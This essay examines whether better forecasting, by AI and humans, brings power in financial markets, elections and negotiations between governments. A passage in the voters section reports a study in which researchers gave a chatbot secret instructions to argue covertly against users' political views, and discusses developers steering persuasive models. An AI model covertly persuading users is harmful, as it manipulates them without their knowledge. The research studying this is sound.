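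Sometimes either of two opposite forecasts would come true if people believed it. A bank may survive if its customers expect it to survive and collapse if they expect a collapse, because they will rush to withdraw their money. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about such self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. A trusted forecaster could publish either prediction about the bank and be right, so comparing its forecasts with events would never reveal that it had chosen the outcome. An AI developer could have the same influence without publishing anything, if most of a bank's customers privately asked its model whether their money was safe.

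## Markets: whether better forecasts bring lasting wealth

Financial markets offer the simplest test of whether prediction brings power. Traders need only capital to act on a forecast, and any edge they have shows up as profit. Their rivals also react within seconds, so an edge has to survive attempts to copy it.

### Why some profit remains

If share prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, research would be a waste of money. But if nobody did any research, prices would contain little information, and the first person to do some could profit greatly. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz modelled this paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, each trader can either pay for information about a share's future value or try to infer it from the price for free. The price is an imperfect guide because it also moves for unrelated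 reasons, such as a family selling shares to buy a house.

Traders pay for research until those who do so are no better off, after the cost, than those who don't. At that point

(uncertainty for someone who sees only the price) ÷ (uncertainty for someone who did the research) = e^(2ac)

Uncertainty is the variance of the share's value, c is the cost of the research, and a is how strongly traders dislike risk. If 2ac is 0.2, traders who only watch the price face 22% more uncertainty than those who do the research. If AI cuts the cost of research to a tenth, the gap falls to 2%.

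Cheap AI forecasts should therefore make prices more accurate and reduce what any one forecaster can gain. But the model assumes that every trader can buy the same research at the same price. A firm could still earn a lasting profit if its research cost much less than its rivals' or if it learned something they couldn't buy.

### How fast an edge grows

In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out what share of their money a bettor should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. At even odds, the best share is f = 2p − 1, where p is the true chance of winning. The average growth rate per bet is then

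g = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

A bettor with a true 54% chance of winning stakes 8% of their money on each bet, which grows the money by about 0.3% per bet and doubles it in roughly 220 bets. With a 62% chance, the bettor stakes 24%, and the money grows by about 2.9% per bet and doubles in 24 bets.

These figures are chances of winning a bet, unlike the average probabilities of 54% to 62% in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. An AI at the bottom of Alexander's range would be right about 64% of the time and would increase its money by about 4% per bet against a market that stayed at 50%.

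Overconfidence is also dangerous when using Kelly's formula. A bettor who has a 54% chance of winning but thinks it is 62% will stake 24% of their capital and lose about 1% per bet, even though the odds are favourable.

Growing at 2.9% per bet, $1,000 would become $1 billion after about 475 bets. This would require other people to accept ever larger bets without changing the odds. If they accepted at most $10,000 per bet, the stake would stop growing once the bettor had about $42,000, and the average profit would stay at $2,400 per bet. Reaching $1 billion would then take more than 400,000 bets.

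Real prediction markets can be shallower than that. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* compared the company's AI forecasts with the prices of 153 markets on the betting exchange Kalshi in February 2026, and simulated investing $100,000 at those prices. It found 24 bets worth making but could place only about half the money. The largest disagreement was over whether SpaceX would launch more than 12 rockets that month, with the market price implying a 6% chance and the AI forecasting 45%. Only $60 of bets were available at a good enough price. The AI may well have been wrong, since the month had two days left and traders could count the launches. A forecaster who bets where they disagree most with the market will also bet on many of their own mistakes.

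Sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. In *The Opportunity*, FutureSearch explains that it avoids sport and cryptocurrency because specialised traders have an advantage there.

### Traders who kept an edge

Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, has kept an edge for decades. Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that its Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after them from 1988 to 2018. Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, told a friend that it was right "50.75 percent of the time". A bettor with an edge that small, sizing bets by Kelly's formula, would need about 6,200 even-money bets to double their money. Medallion could profit from it because it made a huge number of trades, quickly and cheaply.

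Renaissance's Medallion fund is the best evidence that rivals don't always erode a predictive edge. But Renaissance closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993, later bought out the existing ones, and has held its size to roughly $10 billion by paying out profits. At 39% a year, $10 billion would grow to more than $7 trillion in 20 years, which is too much to invest in the patterns that Medallion trades on. Renaissance's funds for outside clients, which hold shares for longer, have done far worse. In 2020 Medallion reportedly gained 76% while the largest of them lost about a fifth.

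High-frequency traders rely instead on speed. When a price changes on one exchange, offers elsewhere are briefly out of date, and firms race to trade on them. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, used London Stock Exchange messages that included failed attempts, whereas ordinary records show only who won. Over nine weeks in 2015, there was about one race a minute in a typical large company's shares, often lasting only 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms won more than 80% of the races.

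The average race was worth only about £2 to the winner. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that such races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, before subtracting the cost of the equipment needed to win them. A few firms can therefore dominate a kind of prediction for years without becoming very powerful, if it doesn't earn them much money.

Language models gave traders a third kind of edge, which seems to have faded quickly. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked ChatGPT whether each news headline was good or bad for a company's shares. They simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news. The simulated profits were large because share prices took time to reflect the news, especially for small companies.

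In a later version of the paper, the strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from about 6.5 in late 2021 to 1.2 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that it fell because traders were adopting language models, which made prices more accurate. That probably explains part of the fall, but the ratio had already dropped to 3.7 in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only that November. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li et al., 2025) tested several published strategies on more companies and over longer periods, and found that much of their apparent advantage disappeared.

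### Profits from AI forecasts in 2026

*Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Theo Summer, a founder of the forecasting startup Preseen, turned $35 into roughly $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Agarwal led the first investment in Preseen, so he isn't a neutral source. The money grew almost fivefold every month, and another seven months at that rate would have produced more than $100 billion. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander recounts asking whether the feat could be repeated. He was told it couldn't, because the AI had already taken the easy money and other people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

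Summer's gain could have been luck. In a fair market, the chance of multiplying a stake 50,000-fold is at most one in 50,000, whatever the method, but if enough people try, someone may manage it, and we will hear about that person rather than the others. Summer's gain looks more like skill because Preseen's bot also did well in forecasting tournaments, including one on finance that it won against humans.

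FutureSearch told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell. Its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, was more cautious in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A portfolio based on stock rankings the company had published in August 2025 looked extremely good ten months later. But Schwarz said that the company's profits on prediction markets fluctuated wildly because it had made too few trades.

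Publishing the rankings in advance meant that FutureSearch couldn't quietly drop the failures, but successful companies still get more attention. Suppose 100 startups without any skill each run a portfolio whose yearly results typically vary by 20 percentage points either side of the market's. About ten will beat the market by at least 25 points in a given year.

Selection can also hide success, because a hedge fund with a real edge has good reason to conceal it, unlike a startup that wants to attract customers by announcing its profits. Schwarz described one fund that tried to judge, within five minutes of a story breaking, whether the news would make the price of Bitcoin more volatile. If that worked, outsiders would probably never notice. He also said that most of the AIs making money on the exchange Polymarket did so by exploiting price differences, reacting faster to news, or earning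 a margin by offering to both buy and sell, rather than by forecasting better than other people.

Both startups sell their forecasts, and Preseen has pilot projects with some of the world's largest hedge funds, according to Agarwal. This suggests that the startups can't keep multiplying their own money with the forecasts, since a company that could wouldn't need customers for long. Each new customer also makes the forecasts less exclusive.

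Established firms are also doing well. Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw assets hit $125bn as quant giant expands AI capabilities* reports record assets at one of the oldest computer-driven hedge funds. That growth shows where investors are putting their money, but not how much AI contributed.

AI may have a larger edge outside the big exchanges, where nobody has yet set an accurate price. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested language models on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training had ended. Each model compared every pair of projects, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more. These predictions produced rankings that could be checked against the money raised.

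The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the results, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. It put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The human evaluators, 346 managers and three investors with business degrees, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45. Combining people with models didn't beat the best model alone.

Thirty projects is a small sample, and picking the top model from a large field after seeing the results probably overstates its skill. Still, several models scored above 0.60. An investor's potential gain is less clear, because money raised on Kickstarter isn't profit, and a promising company can choose whose investment it accepts. Anyone could also use the same models. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that foresight may become a commodity, leaving the advantage with firms that have private data or can act faster.

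Private information can be worth more to a trader than any forecasting model. Fortune (2026) reports that an anonymous trader made $400,000 on Polymarket in January 2026 by betting on the fall of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The bet led to suspicions of insider trading.

### Right about AI and nearly ruined

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the hedge fund Situational Awareness to bet on companies that would profit from AI, especially makers of memory chips and owners of data centres. The fund also uses AI heavily. *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026) reports spending on Claude that amounts to $18 million a year.

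*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund had grown to $45 billion and had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. Even at three dollars, a 25% fall in its holdings would have wiped out its capital. In July 2026 several memory-chip shares fell by about 30%. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet against those shares, expecting its lenders to force it to sell. The lenders demanded more collateral, the fund sold, and its sales pushed prices down further.

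Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel then bought most of the public shares held by Aschenbrenner's fund at more than 10% below the market price. *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), an award notice from Risk.net, says that Citadel later unwound the positions at a profit. Citadel could profit without a better forecast of AI's future because it had cash when Aschenbrenner had none.

The fund lost about two thirds of its value in July, but Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that it was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. This implies that it had more than quintupled its investors' money in the first half. Aschenbrenner's forecast had been valuable, but he bet too much on it, and his rivals only had to predict what he would be forced to do.

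The trading firm Jane Street, which had invested in the fund, was also hurt. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) report in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* that the firm had its first losing month in about a decade. But by mid-August it had still made more than $40 billion in trading revenue, more than in all of 2025. A partner told colleagues that the firm's short-term trading seemed more profitable than ever. A business built on a very large number of small, quick trades could absorb a loss that would have destroyed most funds.

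### Forecasting a whole economy

Someone who could forecast a whole economy better than everyone else could trade its shares, bonds and currency, in markets with far more money than Kalshi. Standard economic models use a fairly small set of equations for quantities such as output and inflation. Agent-based models instead simulate individual households and firms, give them simple rules for spending, hiring and setting prices, and add up the results.

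In *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (2023), Sebastian Poledna and colleagues simulated the Austrian economy with an agent for each person and firm. The model's forecasts were competitive with those of standard models. That was an achievement for a method that had mostly been used for illustration, but it wouldn't give the model's owner enough of an advantage to outguess other bond traders.

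Language models have produced more striking results, but these may partly reflect memory. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024), Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici, of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported asking Google's model PaLM to forecast US inflation retrospectively for 2019 to 2023, using only what people knew at the time. Its forecasts beat a well-known survey of professional forecasters in most years, but its training data covered much of that period. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Mingyin Zhu later showed in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that models can recall past economic figures exactly, and that telling them to ignore what happened later doesn't reliably work.

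Prediction markets provide a fairer comparison, because traders have to commit themselves before the figures come out. Fortune describes a study in which Kalshi's errors were 40.1% smaller than those of consensus forecasts between February 2023 and mid-2025, so it seems possible to do much better than the usual economic forecasts. But Kalshi's prices are public, so a trader gains nothing by matching them, and they are hard to beat. Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* gives the exchange's own estimate of its Brier score, where lower is better, as 0.09 three months before a market closes and 0.02 just before.

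A model can also give its owner influence without being more accurate than rival models. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, rents out a system called Aladdin that estimates how much a portfolio would lose in events such as a sharp rise in interest rates. Insurers, pension funds and some of BlackRock's competitors use it. In 2020 the *Financial Times* found that just a third of Aladdin's clients had $21.6 trillion in assets on the system.

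Critics worry that if so many investors consult one model, they will sell the same things at the same time and cause the losses it predicted. BlackRock replies that users of its Aladdin system set their own assumptions and make their own decisions. That is a fair reply to the idea that Aladdin steers the market, but an insurer that has built its trading and record-keeping around Aladdin still can't leave quickly. This dependence gives BlackRock some power even if Aladdin's forecasts are ordinary.

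### AI developers and trading

An AI developer could use its best model to trade before letting anyone else have it. There is no public evidence that the leading American developers do this, though given Schwarz's point about secrecy, we might not know if they did. They are known to supply traders. The Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞 reported in *對沖基金Millennium夥Anthropic開發AI風險分析工具* that Anthropic's engineers were building an AI risk analyst with the hedge fund Millennium to help its human risk managers. Supplying many funds may be the better business, because a fund would hesitate to share its data with a developer that was also trading against it.

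The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Liang Wenfeng founded both. In January 2025, alarm about DeepSeek's new model cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion in a day. A developer tied to a hedge fund could profit from such a fall by trading on knowledge of its own plans, even if it were not good at predicting the market. Nobody has shown that High-Flyer did this.

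### From trading profits to political power

Traders have occasionally forced a government to change its policy. In September 1992 Britain was committed to keeping the pound above a fixed rate against the German mark. The fund run by George Soros bet about $10 billion that Britain would fail. The government spent its reserves buying pounds and announced two interest-rate rises in one day, then gave up that evening. Soros made about $1 billion. Many other traders had made the same forecast, so he had little predictive edge, but together they had enough money to make Britain's weak commitment too expensive to keep. A government that lets its currency float has no fixed rate for traders to attack.

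More often, traders turn profits into power by spending them on politics, with mixed results. In 2020 Griffin gave nearly $54 million to the campaign against a graduated income tax in Illinois. Voters rejected the tax, although the state's billionaire governor had spent a similar sum supporting it. Two years later Griffin spent $50 million backing a candidate for governor, who came third in the Republican primary. Medallion's profits went to both parties in the 2016 election, when Mercer was one of the largest donors to the Republicans and Simons one of the largest to the Democrats.

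Because of BlackRock's expertise, the Federal Reserve hired it in March 2020 to manage emergency purchases of corporate bonds. This gave a private firm a central role in a public rescue, but the Federal Reserve decided what BlackRock could buy and could end the contract.

Governments keep a great deal of power over even the most successful traders. Hedgeweek's *London quant fund Quadrature generates $8.7bn in trading profits* reports that the firm paid more than £1.14 billion in UK corporation tax for the year, nearly 300 times the £4 million it gave to the Labour Party in 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that within weeks of the July crash, the US markets regulator had sent subpoenas to Wall Street banks for information about Situational Awareness's trades.

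## Voters: whether modelling an electorate wins elections

Unlike a trader, a party gains power from a forecast only by changing how people vote or how their votes become seats. It could use a model of the electorate to forecast the result, simulate public opinion, choose whom to persuade, or draw electoral districts. Companies have been selling such models to politicians since 1959.

### From Simulmatics to Cambridge Analytica

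Ed Greenfield, an advertising executive, founded the Simulmatics Corporation to help the Democrats win back the White House. A team under the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool combined election returns with opinion polls going back to 1952. It sorted voters into 480 types, such as rural Midwestern Protestant women on lower incomes, and simulated how each type would vote.

Greenfield and Pool were promising to forecast how a campaign's choices would change the vote. Bunk's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, an extract from an article by the historian Jill Lepore, includes an example they used to explain the idea. A Democrat who gave a strong civil rights speech might lose 2 to 3% of the vote in Southern states that the party would win anyway, but gain half a percent in a crucial Northern state.

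In 1960 Simulmatics wrote three reports for John F. Kennedy's campaign. One question was whether Kennedy, a Catholic, should openly confront anti-Catholic prejudice. According to *Summer Rerun* (2018), a post on the blog Chicago Boyz, the simulation implied that doing so would lose him eleven states with 122 electoral votes but win him six with 132. The predicted net gain was only 10 electoral votes, so a mistake about one large state would have reversed the advice. The post also notes that Kennedy spoke about faith to ministers in Houston less than three weeks after his brother Robert received the report.

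Pool and Robert Abelson reported in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961) that the simulation's estimates for states outside the South correlated at 0.82 with Kennedy's actual share of the vote, although the polls it used were about two years old. This was impressive, but it tested only the ordinary forecast. Nobody could check the advice, because nobody knows how Kennedy would have done if he had avoided the subject.

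Lepore doubts that Simulmatics' reports made much difference. GPB's review of her book *If Then* (2020) quotes her view that many of the recommendations were already "fairly commonplace political wisdom" among Kennedy's advisers. Kennedy's press secretary denied that the campaign had used the machine at all, but Simulmatics still claimed credit for the victory. The company went bankrupt in 1970.

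Cambridge Analytica made similar claims about its work for the 2016 presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. It said it could predict voters' personalities, partly from Facebook data, and tailor advertisements to them. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), examined the company's computers and found that it had built its models mainly with "off the shelf" tools. Some of the company's staff worried about their bosses' public statements. The company may also have exaggerated when it claimed to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, according to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*.

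Hersh (2018), a political scientist who studies campaign databases, explained to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* why Cambridge Analytica's method probably didn't work. The company treated likely voters as persuadable if it couldn't predict whom they would vote for, but some of those people may have made up their minds years ago. Personality is also hard to predict. When campaigns' models labelled a voter as black or Hispanic, they were wrong about 25 to 30% of the time, and Hersh expected models of personality to be much less accurate.

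Targeting mistakes lose support because voters dislike advertisements meant for someone else. Suppose a tailored advertisement gains 2 points of support among people it suits and loses 4 among people it doesn't. If the model picks the wrong people 30% of the time, the average gain is only 0.2 points, but if that error rate falls to 10%, the gain rises to 1.4. A more accurate model could therefore make a nearly useless tactic worthwhile.

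Hersh stressed that he was very uncertain, since neither Cambridge Analytica nor Facebook had published any experiments. But other research also suggests that political advertising has small effects. The Nation's *What Netflix's 'Great Hack' Gets Wrong About Cambridge Analytica* cites Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's review of 49 field experiments, which found that most forms of paid persuasion had no discernible effect on which candidate people chose in general elections.

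Advertising can also affect whether people vote. The Psychologist describes an experiment that showed people an unusually large number of advertisements for Joe Biden and against Trump. The advertisements raised turnout among people leaning towards Biden by 0.4 percentage points and lowered it among people leaning towards Trump by 0.3. If a campaign had the same effect on a million people in each group in one state, it would shift the margin by 7,000 votes. Biden won Georgia in 2020 by just under 12,000 votes, so even a campaign this large would have decided only an extremely close race.

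### Knowing where to campaign

AI now forecasts political events about as well as the best human forecasters. A campaign can use such a forecast to decide where effort would be worthwhile, if it keeps the forecast private so that voters don't react to it.

Suppose a party has enough money to add one point to its vote in a single seat. Ten seats look equally close, but the party is on course to lose only two of them by less than a point. If it chooses at random, it has a one in five chance of winning an extra seat. With a perfect forecast it would be certain to win one, unless the other party had the same forecast and defended those two seats. In the United States, anyone can read polls and ratings of individual races, so a private model gives a campaign an edge only to the extent that it improves on them.

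### Simulated respondents

Polls and focus groups are slow and expensive, so some researchers instead use simulated respondents, which are language models prompted or trained to answer surveys as particular people or groups would. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) traces the idea back to Simulmatics' 480 voter types.

A researcher typically writes a short profile of a real survey respondent, such as a conservative 55-year-old white man who lives in Ohio and identifies as a Republican. A language model then answers a question as that person. The researcher repeats this for hundreds or thousands of profiles to get what *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) calls a silicon sample. A campaign could test a slogan on the sample in minutes.

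Lisa Argyle and colleagues made the method well known with *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 profiles of people who had answered a large American election survey, and it predicted how each had voted in 2012, 2016 and 2020 with 85% to 89% accuracy. Someone who knew only each person's party could do about as well, because around nine in ten Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate. The model did much worse with people who leaned towards neither party, who are often the voters a campaign most wants to understand.

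Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave their models far more information in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model used each transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The simulated answers matched the real ones about 69% of the time. When the real people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing those answers.

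This was a considerable improvement on short profiles, and a party could in principle interview a representative sample once and question the copies for months. But the test covered opinions people held around the time of the interview, so it didn't show whether the copies' answers would change when the real people changed their minds, for instance after a scandal or a rise in prices.

For *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate social and political groups as particular survey respondents would. Its average ratings were close to those of the real respondents, but its answers varied too little, and the links between people's characteristics and their opinions were often wrong. The researchers also got different results when they changed the wording of the prompt or ran it in a different month.

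Simulated voters whose opinions vary too little would mislead a campaign, as an invented example shows. Voters rate a policy from 0 to 100, and those above 50 support it. The average is 45, and a new slogan raises everyone's rating by 6. If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, support rises from 42% to 52%. If the simulated voters have the correct average but a standard deviation of only 10, their support rises from 31% to 54%. The simulation would make the slogan look more than twice as effective as it is.

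Newer tests give mixed results. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated voters in the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, and OpenAI's GPT-4o models came about as close to the outcome as late polls did. However, those models came out well after the election, so their training data may have included the result. Leah von der Heyde and colleagues had less success with Germany's 2017 election, where GPT-3.5 overestimated support for the Greens and the Left. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes similar problems elsewhere. In the 2024 European Parliament elections, accuracy varied a lot between countries and languages. Simulations can also exaggerate differences between groups, such as old and young voters, even as their overall totals improve.

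These tests may understate what a determined campaign could do. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) studied how well models predicted candidates' favourability in the 2024 presidential election, and notes that its simple questions don't show what a model optimised for accuracy could achieve. The November 2026 midterms would be a much better test for a model trained before them. A simulation that passed would still have to predict how voters respond to a campaign before it could help win an election.

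### How much targeting adds

A campaign that knows its voters could show each of them a different message. Ben Tappin and colleagues compared this with simpler strategies in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They measured how different kinds of people responded to advertisements about a policy, then used machine learning to choose an advertisement for each new participant. On average, targeting was at least 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best advertisement or showing each person a random one.

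If an untargeted advertisement moves opinion by 2 points, a 70% improvement adds only 1.4 points. The advantage of targeting appeared mainly for an immigration bill and not for a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Choosing advertisements by more than one characteristic, such as age as well as party, brought no further gain, so a party doesn't seem to need thousands of facts about each voter to get whatever benefit targeting offers.

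Language models can write a new message for each person. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested this on more than 8,000 people in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (2024). GPT-4 wrote some messages using details such as the reader's age and politics, and others without them. Its messages changed people's minds, but the personalised ones weren't significantly more persuasive overall than the rest. This suggests that a party with one good argument would gain little from tailoring it to each reader.

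### What AI can do in conversation

AI has much larger effects when it can argue with people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of people, many of whom could win up to £1,000. Each persuader exchanged text messages with a stranger about a British policy issue, usually for about 15 minutes. The table shows how far the strangers' agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

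| Persuader | Average shift, points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In another experiment, AI persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children than a control group did, compared with about 7 pence more for professional fundraisers. But giving up part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, so the result doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about acts that require personal sacrifice.

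The AI's advantage apparently came more from how much it wrote than from any special insight into its listeners. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Although these results are good evidence that AI could win arguments, they only weakly support the idea that predicting voters would help it do so.

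The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. If 5% of voters had such a conversation and their votes moved as much as these opinions did, the party would gain about 0.6 points from conversations just before the election, but only 0.1 from conversations several months earlier. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people change their choice of candidate less readily than many of their opinions about policy.

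The other difficulty is getting voters to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a company could avoid this problem by slipping arguments into ordinary use of its chatbot, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally.

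These eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. The effect on a broader set of three questions was small but statistically significant. A different group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points.

The chatbot had few opportunities for covert persuasion. After five weeks, only a third of users had come across the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Even then, 40% never saw the chatbot mention it. The lack of opportunities explains only part of the difference, because among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. Brief remarks may persuade less than a long argument. People also had more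 time to forget them, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some covert remarks were weeks old.

Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would have a larger effect, but it would probably lose more customers and be easier for outsiders to catch.

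The experiment doesn't rule out more ambitious manipulation. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a developer could train a model to be persuasive and could influence many topics at once. They also chose a policy on which they expected views to change easily, so the effect on a well-known candidate might be smaller still. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest a more open way for developers to gain power. If campaigns on both sides depend on the same few models, the developers could favour one side by deciding which positions those models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could equally help small campaigns compete with rich ones.

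### Drawing districts

A party that controls district boundaries can gain seats without changing how anyone votes. In the United States, state legislatures draw many of the districts for the House of Representatives. Drawing them to favour one party is called gerrymandering.

Suppose a party has 50% of the vote in a state with ten districts of equal size. It draws two districts where it gets only 25%, which use up many of its opponents' votes, and spreads its other voters evenly over the remaining eight. It gets 56.25% in each of those and wins eight seats out of ten. But if its share falls by more than 6.25 points in every district, it loses all eight. If the party still gets 25% in each district it gives up, a more cautious map would give up more districts and a riskier one fewer.

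| Districts the party aims to win | Its vote in each of them | Swing that would lose them all |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 7 | 60.7% | 10.7 points |
| 8 | 56.25% | 6.25 points |
| 9 | 52.8% | 2.8 points |

The best map therefore depends on a forecast. If the party expects no swing on average, and swings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, its best choice is the eight-seat map, which wins an average of 7.5 seats. If it expects a swing of 5 points against it, with the same uncertainty, the eight-seat map wins an average of 5.0 seats and the seven-seat map wins 6.5. A party that did not foresee this swing would choose the eight-seat map and win about 1.5 fewer seats on average.

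States normally redraw their districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025, Trump urged Republican states to do it early. In *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump's Gerrymandering Scheme*, Bisognano (2026) counts eight states that passed maps aimed at gaining a total of 16 seats, including five in Texas and four in Florida. A legal challenge kept Missouri from using its map in the midterms. Democrats responded with a map in California aimed at five seats, and a court case in Utah led to a new district that favoured them.

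Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats in the midterms, their highest total since 2008. The Cook Political Report rated nine of the districts that Republicans had redrawn in their own favour as toss-ups or as likely or leaning Democratic, and Republicans lost all nine, according to *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026). In Alabama, the Democrat Shomari Figures won nearly 54% of the vote in a district redrawn to defeat him, according to *Trump's gerrymandering push flops as Democrats win redrawn seats* (News From The States, 2026).

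Bisognano, who runs the Democrats' redistricting committee, called the Republican plan an "utter and complete failure". On his early count, Republicans gained no seats in any of the eight states and lost one in Texas. But his count compares the result with the seats they held before, when voters were much friendlier to them. To judge the new maps, we need to know how many seats Republicans would have won in the same election under the old maps.

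Rakich (2026) later estimated, in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The new maps helped them in Texas and Florida. North Carolina's may have been a "dummymander", a gerrymander that helps the other side, as in the ten-district example after a large swing. Before the election, the Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai had told Cameron that Republicans would do worse without the new maps. Any such estimate has to assume how people would have voted in districts with different boundaries and perhaps different candidates, but it is a much fairer comparison than Bisognano's.

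Of the four uses, drawing districts has the best evidence of changing who holds office. The Republicans' extra seats didn't decide control of the House in 2026, because Democrats won at least 39 more seats than they needed for a majority. They could have in a closer year like 2024, when Republicans won the House by 220 seats to 215 and a change of three seats would have given Democrats control. A map also affects every election until someone replaces it, whereas the effect of a persuasive conversation mostly fades within months.

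However, the party's power over the map comes much more from controlling the legislature than from its predictive model. Both parties have access to past election results for each neighbourhood, which are good enough to draw an effective gerrymander. Better forecasts could help the party in control decide how many seats to try to win, but they wouldn't let the other party draw the districts.

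## Governments: whether AI can anticipate an opponent's decisions

A state that knew how far a rival would go could demand more in negotiations, prepare for the rival's government to fall, or attack when it expected little resistance. But governments are harder to model than electorates because a few people make the decisions, mostly in private, and they often want outsiders to guess wrong. Intelligence agencies have been trying to predict other governments' decisions with computers since at least the early 1980s.

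### Bargaining as arithmetic

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita treats a government's decision as the result of bargaining among everyone with a say in it. An expert on the country estimates each person or faction's preferred position on a numerical scale, their influence, and how much they care about the issue (their salience). Each one's weight is their influence multiplied by their salience. In an invented example, a government is deciding how much to concede in a border dispute, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 100 (everything).

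| Faction | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 10 | 90 | 0.5 | 45 |
| President | 50 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| Finance ministry | 80 | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |

The first forecast is the weighted median, the position at which the running total of the weights passes half of the overall total. In this example, it is the president's position, 50. The full model then simulates rounds of bargaining, in which factions press one another to move, until no faction gains by pressing further.

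Small errors in the expert's estimates can greatly change the forecast. If a shooting at the border raised the army's salience to 0.95, the forecast would still be 50. At 0.96, the army would have more than half the total weight, and the forecast would drop to 10.

The CIA compared the model's forecasts with those of its own analysts on scores of issues before the outcomes were known. Stanley Feder, a former senior analyst there, said the model was "accurate 90 percent of the time", according to *The New Nostradamus*, a profile of Bueno de Mesquita. But in his article on the tests, reprinted in a 1995 collection of declassified CIA papers, Feder reported that conventional analysis was also right about 90% of the time. The model's advantage was that its forecasts were more precise, and they were exactly right twice as often.

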